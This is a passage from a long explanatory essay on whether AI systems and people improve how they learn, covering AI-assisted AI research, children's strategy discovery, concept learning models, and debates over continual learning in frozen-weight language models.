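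AlphaEvolve thus helped train the kind of model it runs on. Its developers called these gains moderate and said that the feedback from one version to the next took months. A 1% saving in training time does not make the next model 1% better at finding savings, so the saving gives no direct estimate of r, the strength of the feedback in Yudkowsky's argument.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. The company did not find a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

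These two findings are compatible. Suppose Claude instantly finished tasks that had filled 26% of a project's time, and the rest took as long as before. The project would run only about 35% faster (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). To double its speed, Claude would have to eliminate half the original time. This is not an estimate of Anthropic's actual gain, because Anthropic's percentage may not correspond to working time and AI can also speed up the tasks that people lead. Measuring the feedback would require knowing how much a better Claude shortens the time needed for the next improvement of the same size.

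## How people change their strategies and concepts

Human brains have kept the same basic design, as Yudkowsky pointed out, but people can still change much of how they think. A pupil who solves equations by guessing may learn to factor them instead, which changes her strategy. She may start testing each new method on an easy case before trusting it, which changes how she searches for strategies. She may also learn about negative numbers, so that 3 − 5 has an answer, which changes the concepts she uses to pose problems. Psychologists know most about changes of strategy, because they can watch one happen within a few weeks.

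### How children find a shorter way to add

Adults usually teach young children to add on their fingers. For 2 + 5, the child counts out two fingers, counts out five more and then counts them all. Psychologists call this the sum strategy. Older children start from the larger number, saying "five", then "six, seven". This is called the min strategy because the number of counts equals the smaller, or minimum, number.

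Siegler and Jenkins (1989) studied the change in eight children aged four and five. *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses* (Jones and VanLehn, 1991) describes the procedure. The researchers interviewed each child every week for 11 weeks and set about 15 addition problems each time. They filmed the sessions, asked how the child had reached each answer and told the child whether it was correct. As far as the researchers could tell, the children's school taught only the sum strategy, and they gave the children no help with methods themselves. Seven of the eight children still began to use the min strategy.

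The change usually has intermediate stages, which Giles, Perfors and Mollica, in *Rational cascades in strategy discovery*, set out as follows.

| Strategy | What the child counts for 2 + 5 | Counts | Counts for a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 to 2, 1 to 5, 1 to 7 | 14 | 2(a + b) |
| Shortcut sum | 1 to 7 | 7 | a + b |
| Counting on from the first number | 3 to 7 | 5 | b |
| Min | 6 to 7 | 2 | The smaller of a and b |

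Siegler and Jenkins found no sign that children discovered the min strategy because they were stuck, although many theories of learning at the time assumed that people look for new methods for that reason. Children first used the strategy on ordinary problems such as 2 + 5 and 3 + 1, and some had already solved the same problem with an older strategy. They took longer than usual on the problem where they made the discovery and on those just before it, but these problems were not especially difficult for them. Problems such as 23 + 1, designed to make the sum strategy impractical, did not prompt the discovery, but they did lead children who already knew the min strategy to use it more.

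A reward for correct answers alone would not have produced this change, because both strategies give the right answer. The new strategy was faster and gave the children fewer chances to miscount.

The new strategy did not immediately replace the old ones. Each child kept using several, sometimes switching from one problem to the next. Education for Thinking's *Microgenetic Method* reports that studies observing the same learners many times during a change repeatedly find that people use a range of strategies on the same task, and that the better ones gradually become more common.

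### What a learner needs to make the discovery

*SCADS* (1998) describes Shrager and Siegler's computer model of these discoveries. The model starts with the sum strategy and a memory that gradually associates problems with their answers. One module proposes new strategies by changing existing ones, and another rejects proposals that could not work, such as a strategy that leaves out one of the two numbers. The model discovers the same strategies as children, in the same order, without failing first. It also keeps using several strategies for a long time.

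Shrager and Siegler included the rejection module in their model because the children almost never tried a faulty strategy, which they would have done if they were experimenting at random. In *Two Plus Three Is Five* (2014), Hansen, McKenzie and McClelland object that the model does not explain where the module's knowledge comes from. A child would need to understand a good deal about addition to reject faulty strategies before trying them. The model also changes strategies much faster than children do.

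Hansen and colleagues propose that old habits keep children away from faulty strategies. Their model learns by reinforcement and chooses among five actions, such as counting out one of the numbers or raising another finger. It starts with the sum strategy and a weak tendency to continue any count it has begun. For 2 + 3, it may therefore count "one, two" and carry on to five instead of starting again at one. This is the shortcut sum strategy. Later, it uses a stored result instead of counting to the first number. Starting with the larger number brings the reward sooner, so the model does this more often.

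This model has no module that judges strategies, yet it roughly reproduces how children's use of the strategies changes over time. But Hansen and colleagues chose its five actions, gave it the tendency to continue counting, and limited it to sums of up to five. The model explains how a child with suitable habits could avoid most faulty strategies, but much of that explanation depends on the habits.

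Giles and colleagues give teaching a larger role. Their model considers strategies built from a few operations: counting, comparing two numbers and choosing between two actions. It favours strategies that are simple, accurate and fast. Without teaching, it starts by counting on from the first number and moves straight to the min strategy, skipping the two strategies that children use first. When the model first has to match a teacher's answers and response times, it learns the sum strategy first and then goes through the other three stages in order. The shortcut sum comes second because it is faster than the taught strategy but still fits the teacher's example fairly well. *A rational cascade from teaching explains strategy discovery in development* reports that the result is the same whether the model favours speed or accuracy.

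All three models reproduce the children's progress using a fixed method for finding strategies. So the discoveries are good evidence that children can improve a strategy without instruction, but they don't show that the children became better at discovering strategies.

### How far ahead skilled players plan

Siegler and Jenkins could see many of the children's steps because they counted aloud or on their fingers. Board game players search for a move silently, so researchers have to infer the search from the moves they make. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) did this for a game in which two players try to get four pieces in a row on a 4-by-9 board. The game is new to most people and simple to learn, but has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions.

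The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model scores positions by counting features such as three pieces in a row, then looks ahead along the most promising line and discards poor branches. It leaves out some features at random, as a person might through inattention. Its planning depth is the number of moves in the best line it finds. In games between people, the model predicted 40.8% of moves exactly. In another experiment, the squares it considered tended to be those that players looked at.

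Thirty people then played against computer opponents in five sessions. By the last session, they had gained about 90 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against players at their original level. Their estimated planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session, or one move in total. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of the 90 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The players did not get better at weighing the features of a position.

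The researchers found the same increase in depth and attention among 1,000 people who played at least 100 games each on a mobile app. These players also became better at weighing features, perhaps because they had started out worse at it. In both groups, the deeper planning did not come from taking more time. In a separate experiment with time limits of 5, 10 and 20 seconds per move, people planned further ahead when they had more time, but they did not play better. They also seemed to overlook more, which may have cancelled the benefit.

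These results bear on an old debate about whether expertise comes mostly from recognizing patterns or from looking ahead (summarized in *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters, 2023). In this game, practice improved how people searched, whereas AlphaZero's search procedure stays fixed.

The evidence for deeper planning is indirect, since the depth comes from a model of the player. The typical planning depth of four to six moves in these experiments doesn't mean that people have a definite plan for each move, because later moves in a line are less certain in the model. Van Opheusden and colleagues obtained similar results with several other versions of the model, so the increase in depth doesn't depend on one detail of its design. But the model always uses the same basic search, so although the study shows that people search further and more carefully, it could not easily show them adopting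 a new kind of search.

### Learning how to plan and how to investigate

People can also adapt how they plan to suit a problem. Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) calculated the best planning strategies for different tasks, accounting for the effort of thinking, and tracked people's planning through their mouse movements. People changed strategies between tasks roughly as calculated, but departed from the best strategies in systematic ways. No single rule of thumb explained their behaviour. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* studied problems that required planning one to eight steps ahead. At every level, the model that best matched people's first plans had a planning depth equal to the number of steps required.

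These studies show that people choose a suitable search method, but adults might have learned all the methods they needed long before the study. The psychologists Ruiqi He and Falk Lieder have studied how people learn them. In their tasks, a person plans a route and pays a small fee each time she clicks on a place to reveal its reward. Her clicks show what she considers, in what order and when she stops. If the largest rewards usually lie at the end of a route, for example, she can learn to inspect the end first. The psychologists model this as reinforcement learning applied to the steps of planning. In such a model, people change how they search, but the reinforcement learning rule that produces the change stays the same.

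Learning to design experiments is a clearer case of learning how to learn. Suppose a child wants to know whether a ball's weight affects how far it rolls after leaving a ramp. If she uses a heavier ball and also makes the ramp steeper, she can't tell which change made the difference. Changing one thing at a time solves this problem, and it works equally well for testing fertilizers on plants, so a child who learns this method can find answers she was never taught.

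Chen and Klahr (1999) review two early attempts to improve children's use of this method. In a 1974 study, seven- and eight-year-olds had four training sessions over four weeks. Most of those who were good at picking out a shape from a distracting background learned the method. In a 1976 study, fourth and fifth graders improved during a 15-week programme of problems that required it.

*Strategies of Knowledge Acquisition* followed adults at a community college and children approaching adolescence for ten weeks. Each participant worked on problems about physical and social subjects twice a week. During the study, the researchers introduced new subjects to see whether better strategies carried over. The two groups started at similar levels and both improved their strategies for acquiring knowledge, but the children improved less. Because it introduced new material, this study comes closer than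 the studies of addition to testing whether people had become better learners.

### New concepts of number and heat

A child who discovers the min strategy already knows what numbers are. The psychologist Susan Carey has tried to explain how children first acquire the concept of a whole number. In her account, infants start out able to keep track of up to three or four objects and to compare larger groups approximately. Neither ability lets them reliably distinguish seven objects from eight.

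*How to grow a self* summarizes the beginning of the process Carey describes. Until age two, most children don't seem to understand number words, and between 24 and 30 months they begin to understand "one". At this stage a child may be able to recite "one, two, three, four, five", but if an adult asks for three toys, she hands over a random handful. Some months later she learns what "two" means, and then what "three" means.

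Carey thinks the child then notices that each step along the memorized list, from "one" to "two" and from "two" to "three", corresponds to adding one object. The child concludes that the same holds for the rest of the list. She can now count out seven objects, although she never learned the meaning of "seven" separately. Carey calls the memorized list a placeholder because the child learns the words and their order before she has the concepts that give them meaning.

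Critics have found two gaps in this account. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield pointed out that a child who knows only the first few numbers has equally good evidence for a system that starts again after ten, so that the next word means one object. Something else must lead her to the usual system. Davidson, Eng and Barner found in 2012 that many children who could count out any number they were asked for did not know that adding one object to a set always means using the next number word. Children may therefore learn counting as a procedure before they grasp the general rule.

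Carey compares children's conceptual changes with those of scientists. With Marianne Wiser, she examined the work of the Accademia del Cimento, a group of experimenters in seventeenth-century Florence. They had thermometers but used one concept for both heat and temperature. About a century later, Joseph Black in Scotland separated the two. A large pot and a small cup of boiling water have the same temperature, but the pot can melt more ice because it holds more heat. Melting ice takes in heat while its temperature stays at 0°C. This would be a contradiction if heat and temperature were the same thing, so an experimenter with only the older concept could not ask how much heat the ice absorbs.

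### Fodor's objection

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in the 1970s that nobody can learn a fundamentally new concept. In his view, learning a concept means forming a hypothesis about it and testing it against evidence. A child who learns the word "uncle" may test the hypothesis that an uncle is a parent's brother. To state it, she must already have the concepts of parent and brother. If a concept has no simpler parts, the hypothesis has to contain the concept itself. On this account, learning can show a person which of her concepts a word expresses, but it cannot let her think anything that her existing concepts could not already express. Fodor concluded that basic concepts must be innate.

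One reply to Fodor rejects his description of learning. Carey and philosophers such as Eric Margolis argue that a person can acquire a symbol before it has its full meaning. On their view, the symbol gains that meaning through its relations to other symbols and to things in the world, as number words do when children connect them with sets of objects. Fodor answered that the crucial step is still a hypothesis, because to conclude that each number word means one more than the word before, the child must already be able to think "one more than". Carey's account describes in detail what happens before and after this step, but it is less clear about how the child becomes able to take it.

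One can also accept the argument but find its conclusion much less surprising. A small set of basic operations is enough to write any computer program. If people are born with something similar, they can in principle express an enormous range of concepts, but they will never think of most of them because the search would take too long. It then matters less whether a new concept was already expressible than whether the person could find it. The same is true of the strategies that a language model could in principle write out but almost never does.

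Learning one concept can make another much easier to find. Suppose a concept consists of eight operations, each chosen from ten basic ones, which gives 10⁸, or 100 million, possible combinations. If the first four operations form a useful concept of their own, the learner can find it in at most 10,000 attempts and store it as an eleventh operation. The full concept then takes only five choices from eleven operations, or 161,051 combinations. The two searches together cover at most about 171,000 combinations, nearly 600 times fewer than the original search. The stored operation doesn't let the learner express anything new, but it makes a concept that was practically impossible to find fairly easy to find.

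### Building a concept from an earlier one

Zhao, Lucas and Bramley (2023), in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, tested whether people reuse concepts in this way. In their experiments, a "magic egg" with stripes and spots touched a stick made of segments and changed its length. The hidden rule was

new length = stripes × old length − spots.

An egg with two stripes and one spot would turn a three-segment stick into a five-segment stick. Participants saw three examples, wrote down a guess and predicted the results for eight new pairs. They then saw three more examples, with the first three still visible, and repeated both tasks.

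One group first saw eggs that had only stripes, so they could discover the multiplication before dealing with spots. Another group saw the same six examples with the two halves swapped, so both groups ended up with the same evidence. The table combines two experiments with 330 participants in total, some of whom saw other sets of examples.

| | Simple examples first | Complex examples first |
|---|---|---|
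| Final predictions that matched the rule | 44.7% | 22.6% |
| Participants who described the rule | 37.8% | 6% |
| Participants whose first guess was complicated | 31.7% | 89% |

Guessing at random would have given about 6% correct predictions. Of the people who saw the simple examples first and discovered that one feature multiplied the length, 79% went on to find the full rule. In the other group, half of those who started with complicated guesses kept or elaborated them, even after seeing the simple examples. An early concept can therefore also prevent a person from finding a better one.

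A further test used examples that fitted two rules. For the egg with two stripes and one spot, one rule multiplies first and gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5, while the other subtracts first and gives 2 × (3 − 1) = 4. Among participants who had learned about multiplication first, nearly a quarter described the multiply-first rule, and only one person described the other. To check whether people simply prefer to multiply before subtracting, as in ordinary arithmetic, the researchers also reversed the order of the examples. In the original order, 25.4% of participants described the multiply-first rule, compared with 8.7% in the reversed order. The concepts people had already formed thus influenced which new ones they built, as expected if people store earlier concepts.

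In Zhao and colleagues' model, the learner searches for rules that fit the examples, stores up to three good ones along with their parts, and then uses these as basic operations. This adds to its concepts without changing the procedure for searching and storing.

DreamCoder, a program that Ellis, Wong and colleagues described in 2021, applies a similar idea to larger problems. It starts with a set of tasks and a small library of basic operations, and searches for programs that solve the tasks. It then looks for pieces that many solutions share, and adds a piece to the library as a new operation if this makes the library and the solutions shorter overall. For example, a piece with five operations that occurs in ten programs takes up 50 operations, while storing it once and referring to it ten times takes 15. DreamCoder also trains a neural network to predict which operations a new task will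 need, so later searches start with more promising programs.

Over several rounds, DreamCoder built new operations out of ones it had added to its library earlier, and used them to write a program that sorts a list of numbers. The same program written in the original operations is so long that finding it by trying every possibility would take far longer than the age of the universe. People supplied the tasks, the first operations and the rules for searching and extending the library. These rules stayed the same throughout, so DreamCoder is good evidence that a fixed learning procedure can produce useful new concepts, although everything it learns could in principle be written in the original operations.

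### Searching for ways to revise a rule

A learner can also shorten a search by changing what each step does. Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues studied this in *Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (2024), using rules that turn one list of numbers into another. One rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7]. In each of 11 trials, a person saw a new list, typed a prediction and then saw the right answer. The researchers analysed results from 389 people on 100 rules, with about 16 people per rule.

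On average, people gave the right list in 52% of trials, with a range of 4% to 87% across rules. At least half of the learners mastered 54 of the rules within eight trials. Most of those who described their background had no programming experience, and they did almost as well as experienced programmers.

The researchers compared people with two programs that search for rules, Fleet and MPL. Fleet makes small random changes to a possible rule and usually keeps those that improve it. MPL searches over metaprograms, which are programs that revise other programs. A metaprogram can combine eight kinds of revision, such as storing the examples, breaking a list into its first item and the rest, or merging several similar rules into one.

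For the doubling rule, MPL first stores the example as it stands. It then breaks the example into smaller cases:

- for [1, 3, 9, 7], write 1, 1 and continue with [3, 9, 7];
- for [3, 9, 7], write 3, 3 and continue with [9, 7].

The next revision compares these cases, keeps what they share and replaces what differs with a variable. The resulting general rule is to write the first item twice and continue with the rest. Three revisions thus produce a program that Fleet would have to assemble from many small pieces.

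MPL judges both the revisions and the program they produce. It gives each possibility an initial weight proportional to

√(P(revisions) × P(program)),

where each P is higher for shorter descriptions. Storing all the examples takes only one revision, so the first factor alone would encourage the program to memorize. The second factor counts against this because a list of memorized examples makes a long program. When the researchers removed either factor, MPL did much worse.

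With 500,000 search steps per trial, both programs learned about as well as people. With 5,000 steps, Fleet learned far fewer rules, while MPL still learned at least 84% as many as before. Even 5,000 steps may be more than a person could take. Three quarters of people's responses took less than 30 seconds, which leaves time for only 30 to 60 steps if each takes half a second to a second. MPL did worse with so few steps, but even with 20 its results stayed within the range of human performance.

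Both programs can express the same rules, so MPL's advantage comes entirely from how it searches. The result supports the idea that people have methods for revising their hypotheses as well as concepts to build them from, but it doesn't show that people use these eight revisions. Rule and colleagues chose most of the test rules to suit the kinds of reasoning that MPL can use, and MPL failed completely on 12 that required other kinds of repetition. These included reversing a list and adding up its numbers, which people got right more than half the time.

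MPL also never adds a new kind of revision to its original eight, whereas people seem to learn many of their methods. The researchers want future models to have a language that grows, as DreamCoder's does, but they say it is still unclear how to model people's apparent ability to create genuinely new symbols. Fodor's objection therefore still applies to these models, which all build new concepts from parts that somebody supplied.

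### What people inherit and cannot rewrite

People often change their strategies and concepts slowly. After learning their first number word, children take a year or more to learn to count out a set of any size. About a century passed between the Florentine experiments and Black's distinction between heat and temperature. Even the short experiment with eggs and sticks showed that an early idea can keep people from finding a simpler one.

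People also learn many of their strategies from others. The children in Siegler and Jenkins's study invented the min strategy, but adults had taught them the number words and the sum strategy. In *How Children Change Their Minds*, Alibali (1999) studied children learning to solve equations. Some received no help, some heard only whether their answers were right, and others were also taught a principle, an analogy or a procedure. Those who were taught were especially likely to come up with new strategies. Teaching can therefore help children find new strategies as well as give them finished ones.

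The psychologist Cecilia Heyes argues in her 2018 book *Cognitive Gadgets* that people also inherit ways of thinking through culture. Reading is the clearest example, because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved genes for reading, yet learning to read changes how a person's brain handles words and images. Heyes thinks people similarly learn from others how to imitate, use language and understand other minds. Other psychologists dispute this, partly because some of these abilities seem to appear very early in life. If Heyes is right, much of the improvement in how people learn has taken place over many generations, as groups kept and passed on useful ways of thinking, so that no individual had to discover them all.

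These inherited methods depend on processes that nobody chooses. Connections between nerve cells grow stronger or weaker depending on the cells' activity and on chemical signals such as dopamine. Genes and development determine the rules for these changes. Sleep, stress and drugs can affect how well the process works, but a person cannot inspect the rules and replace them with better ones. A student who stops rereading her notes and starts testing herself may learn much more from an hour of study. She has changed the experience that reaches her brain, but her nerve cells still adjust their connections by the same rules.

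## Whether a model with fixed weights can take up a new concept

A language model's weights usually stop changing before people begin to use it. After that, it can learn only in context, from the user's text and its own notes. In-context learning works well for many tasks, but researchers disagree about whether it could ever give a model a whole system of concepts that was missing from its training data, or whether that would require further changes to the weights.

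### Copying a learner and copying its learning

In March 2026 Steven Byrnes returned to the limits of transformers in a forum post about continual learning, in which a learner keeps gaining lasting knowledge and skill after its original training has ended. He meant building new knowledge on earlier knowledge and discovering things that nobody showed the learner, as well as keeping track of new facts. His examples were AlphaZero, which starts from random weights and improves over a million games, and a person who spends twenty years becoming an expert. He wrote that no set of notes would let a 15-year-old skip those twenty years.

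Byrnes's main argument is about models trained to imitate. Suppose a program learns the Atari game Breakout by reinforcement learning, changing its weights as it plays. A transformer is trained on a million steps of this to predict each next move, and then plays on by itself with its weights frozen. Byrnes doubts that it would keep improving over the next ten million moves to the point of using strategies that the first program had never shown.

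The teacher improves because its update rule keeps changing its weights, and each change builds on the ones before. The frozen transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its activations alone. An ideal imitator that considered every possible program could work out the teacher's update rule and run it, but training a transformer finds only the best match among the computations its layers can carry out. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to learn what a large learning algorithm will do after millions of steps is to run it, with its weights changing.

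Byrnes accepts that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning, as von Oswald and colleagues showed with gradient descent. He also thinks a language model can imitate someone before and after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, but can't imitate the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to a field missing from its training data. He warns readers that he isn't claiming language models are stupid or could never become superintelligent.

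In a related exchange, another forum writer objected that imitation could train a model to run a learning algorithm, including real gradient steps. Byrnes agreed in principle, if people had first written down a family of learning algorithms with adjustable parameters and the teacher was one of them. Imitation would then only have to find the right parameters, much as tuning finds the constant c in a tree search. But such a system would change its weights during use, so the concession doesn't apply to a frozen model.

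### Students that seem to overtake their teachers

Some researchers have trained transformers on records of reinforcement learning agents getting better at a task, and reported that the transformers then improved at new tasks without changes to their weights. Byrnes thinks these experiments confuse learning how to learn with learning good moves. He compared them to a person watching a friend take twenty attempts to beat a video game opponent, then beating the same opponent in two. The person watching has learned how to beat that opponent but may be no better at learning.

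Byrnes proposed cutting off the training records well before the teacher reaches its best play, then seeing whether the student goes on to do better than anything in them. A commenter cited a graph in which a student had apparently done this. Byrnes replied that the student had probably trained on later parts of the teacher's run, which the graph left out. The commenter agreed that he had misread the graph, and became less confident about the same paper's results on unfamiliar tasks.

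Another commenter trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard algorithm for choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. The training covered 50 steps, and the network continued to learn up to step 100. A network can therefore keep applying a simple learning rule for more steps than it was trained on. But this rule needs only a count and an average for each machine, which is much simpler than building one concept on another.

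### A model that has never seen linear algebra

In the comments, Byrnes proposed a thought experiment in which a language model is trained on text without linear algebra or anything that depends on it, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context window. Byrnes predicted that the model would fail at hard questions that go beyond the books, and noted that nobody had run the experiment.

He expects failure because the concepts depend on one another. A reader can't understand eigenvectors without matrix multiplication, or matrix multiplication without matrices. For each token it writes, the model runs the same weights over the textbook, and its first layer starts again from the bare words. The number of layers limits how many concepts it can build on one another before it has to write the next token. If a model had 50 layers and needed five to work out each new concept from the previous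 one, a chain of ten concepts would use every layer and leave none for answering the question. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many layers a new concept takes.

A person with the same books might need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read. A sentence that meant nothing to her in the first week would make sense in the fourth. Byrnes added that sending her notes back to her earlier self would help very little, because the earlier self would still have to do the learning.

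As indirect evidence, he also noted that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, and that models tend to struggle with unusual private software that has many interdependent parts. Both facts fit his view but have other explanations. For example, training data would be worth buying even if models could learn the same material in context, because processing a textbook again for every question is expensive.

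### Notes and stored activations

The most persistent critic in the thread replied that writing removes the limit on depth, because a chain of thought adds successive steps without adding layers. A model that had worked out what a matrix is could write itself an explanation, which it might then need only a few layers to absorb on later passes. If good notes reduced each concept in the example from five layers to one, the chain of ten concepts would take ten layers and leave forty free.

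He also saw little difference in principle between changing weights and storing activations. As a transformer processes text, it stores the numbers that each layer computes for each token, and attention lets later tokens use them. For the next token, these stored numbers can have the same effect as updated weights, because both change what the network computes.

Another commenter pointed out that a layer can use only what the layers below it computed for earlier tokens, so the results of late layers reach early ones only through the tokens the model writes. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas each layer may compute thousands of numbers for a single token. The critic agreed but thought models might manage despite this restriction.

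Byrnes answered that notes are just more text. The textbooks presumably already explain that a matrix can represent a linear transformation, and a model that can't understand that sentence in a textbook won't understand it in its own notes. In his view, no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a model that had never been exposed to linear algebra.

The critic agreed that this would settle the matter if it were true, but he thought such a text might exist for some model in the near future. Reinforcement learning could reward a model for writing explanations that suit its early layers, noticing when it hasn't understood something, and trying another explanation. He admitted that current models are bad at this and that the discussion had made him slightly less confident. The exchange ends with the two still disagreeing about whether a good enough explanation could exist.

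The argument from depth is strongest when a model needs a long chain of unfamiliar concepts at once. It is much weaker for a single new concept that rests on familiar ones. It also can't show that good notes never work, since a network with fixed weights can follow a program written in its input. Byrnes accepts that a language model could simulate any computer in this way, but says it could do so without understanding what the computer was doing.

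Ordinary training may give a model little practice at learning from its own notes. Another forum writer observed that the long texts used in training are mostly books and documents, which rarely record someone failing, getting feedback and improving. *When Memories Get Good*, a forum post, proposes rewarding a model during training for writing useful notes and for understanding them, while penalizing long notes so that they still fit in the context window. The author had not tested the idea and saw some risk that the notes would become too dense for people to read.

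The critic's last point was that automating AI research might require few new concepts. Statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed ones, and models learn them in training. Byrnes made a similar point about programming. An expert usually learns something from a task that takes eight hours. But a model may only have to recombine what it learned in training, because it may have been trained on two billion lines of code, which would take a person a century to read, day and night. Success on long programming tasks is therefore weak evidence that a model can take up new concepts, and a model could be very useful without that ability.

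### Updating weights while reading

Byrnes's argument doesn't apply to a system whose weights keep changing. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model that trains on its input as it reads. The model takes gradient steps to reduce its error in predicting the next token, so its weights gradually store information from the text.

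They first tried this on a toy transformer without attention, which has access only to the current token. The updates helped only a little when they started from ordinary trained weights. They then added an outer loop that used gradients to find starting weights that made the updates more effective. With those weights, the toy model predicted text almost as well as a transformer with full attention. The update rule was gradient descent both times, so the improvement came from the better starting weights.

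The full model can attend to the last 8,000 or so tokens, and its weights have to store anything earlier. It updates them once per thousand tokens, or about 128 times for a text of 128,000 tokens. Only the last quarter of the layers change, and each of these also contains a block of fixed weights to protect what the model learned in its original training. The attention weights stay frozen because updating them made the outer loop unstable. People chose all these arrangements and the update rule.

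A version with 3 billion parameters benefited from longer texts as much as a transformer with full attention did, and was 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. These results concern how well the model predicts text, which needn't involve any new concepts. The model starts each new text from the same initial weights, so it doesn't build on what it learned from the last one. Byrnes had in mind millions of updates that build on one another, far more than the 128 updates here.

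### Turning a document into weights

*Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), by Charakorn and colleagues, uses a trained network instead of the usual gradient descent to produce a LoRA, or low-rank adapter, which is a small addition to a model's weights. A matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million numbers. An adapter can change it by adding the product of two matrices, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which together contain only 65,536. The frozen language model processes a document, and the trained network, called a hypernetwork, turns the model's activations into an adapter in one pass. With the adapter, the same model can answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt.

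Training thus produces the procedure that turns a document into a weight change, while people choose the adapter's form and how to train the hypernetwork. According to *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026), which presents a similar method, the hypernetwork learns to do the work of context distillation, a slower process that trains a model to answer without a document as it would with the document in its context.

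*Internalizer* (2026) applied the idea to a model with 284 billion parameters, twenty times larger than any earlier one. Its hypernetwork first trained on reproducing documents. The model was then tested with an adapter made from an unfamiliar document of up to 4,096 tokens. Given the correct text up to each token, it predicted 84.9% of the document's tokens correctly, about 22 percentage points more than without the adapter. If its errors were independent, it would get 20 tokens in a row right only about 4% of the time, so it would often make mistakes reciting the document unaided. The paper calls the system a basis for further work and does not measure its accuracy on real tasks.

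When a commenter raised Doc-to-LoRA as a counterexample, Byrnes replied that it wasn't continual learning in his sense. It may not be a counterexample, because the hypernetwork gets its information from the frozen model's reading of the document. If that model can't interpret a chapter on eigenvectors, the adapter may store the chapter's words without its ideas. Repeating the process might help, because a model with an adapter for the first chapter could read the second one differently. *vSFT* (2026) repeatedly uses generated adapters to update an agent's weights, once each time a supervisor comments on its work, though learning from feedback on a task is a different problem from learning a new branch of mathematics.

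### A model that writes its own training data

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) have a language model generate its own training data. Their system, SEAL, reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage. Gradient descent then trains an adapter on these statements, and the updated model answers questions about the passage without having it in context.

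An outer loop trains the model to write better self-edits. The model writes five for each passage, the program tests the model that results from training on each, and the model then trains on the self-edit that helped most. Zweiger and colleagues ran two rounds of 50 passages. They also tried GRPO, the update rule behind DeepSeek-R1, but found it unstable here. The table gives the share of questions a 7-billion-parameter model answered correctly after training on one passage, or on 200 at once.

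| Training material | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's statements | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and statements by GPT-4.1, a much larger model | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone had almost no effect, so the form of the material matters a lot. Learning to write self-edits raised the score by 7.3 points with one passage but only 2.8 with 200. The second figure is less certain because a score based on 974 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points.

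In a second experiment, the model also chose parts of the update procedure. It saw a few examples of a visual puzzle from the ARC benchmark, then decided how to rotate, flip or resize them to make more training examples, what step size to use and how many times to go through the data. After outer training, 29 of 40 self-edits (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 (20%) before. The test used only eight puzzles. A configuration designed by people solved all eight, but the researchers had chosen puzzles that could be solved that way.

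SEAL gives the model more control over its own learning than the other two methods do, because the model writes its own training data and, for the puzzles, chooses its training settings. People still wrote the gradient step, the list of options and the outer loop, and every passage came with questions and answers for scoring. Testing one self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds, so testing a round of 250 one at a time would take two to three hours. When the model learned a series of passages one after another, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually fell. SEAL's outer loop did not reward remembering, although an outer loop can, as Irie and colleagues showed with their self-referential network.

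Zweiger and colleagues picked these passages because the model could already understand them when they were in its context. SEAL therefore moved information the model could already understand into its weights. Linear algebra would be a different test, because the model would have to change its weights to understand the material at all.

### What would count as a new concept

Byrnes thinks continual learning has to change the weights, but Tsvi Benson-Tilsen doubts that the present way of changing them would be enough. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with the AI researcher Abram Demski, Benson-Tilsen distinguishes copying an idea from getting it "originarily", which means working it out for oneself, even if others already have it. In his view, children form the concept of a chair largely by themselves and then attach the word to it, while language models take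 their concepts from human text. He has also argued that a language model in continual training would still need too much data and would rarely form new concepts or rework old ones, which people do quickly.

Demski accepted that language models did poorly on novel tasks and needed far more data than people. When he discussed category theory with one, it explained textbook material well but made basic mistakes when asked to apply it in a new way. He hadn't repeated this with models trained to reason at length, so the example is weak evidence about later systems. He also thought the faults might be temporary. In the BabyLM Challenge, a competition, transformers trained on about as much language as a person hears reached the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019, after changes to their design and repeated passes over the data.

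Demski also cited work by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained language models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function. The models could sometimes write the function's code, although the training data never contained it. They had inferred something new from scattered examples, but they could express it in a programming language they had already learned.

It is hard to say when a combination of old concepts counts as a new one. In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's earlier post, *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023), a reader asked which achievements would surprise him. He answered that a new mathematical definition would not be enough, because a short script could print thousands of the form "a space in which every subset with property P also has property Q", and a few might be useful. A category such as "red and smaller than a microwave"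 would not count either. He would be impressed if a language model had been the first to find one of the standard notions of curvature.

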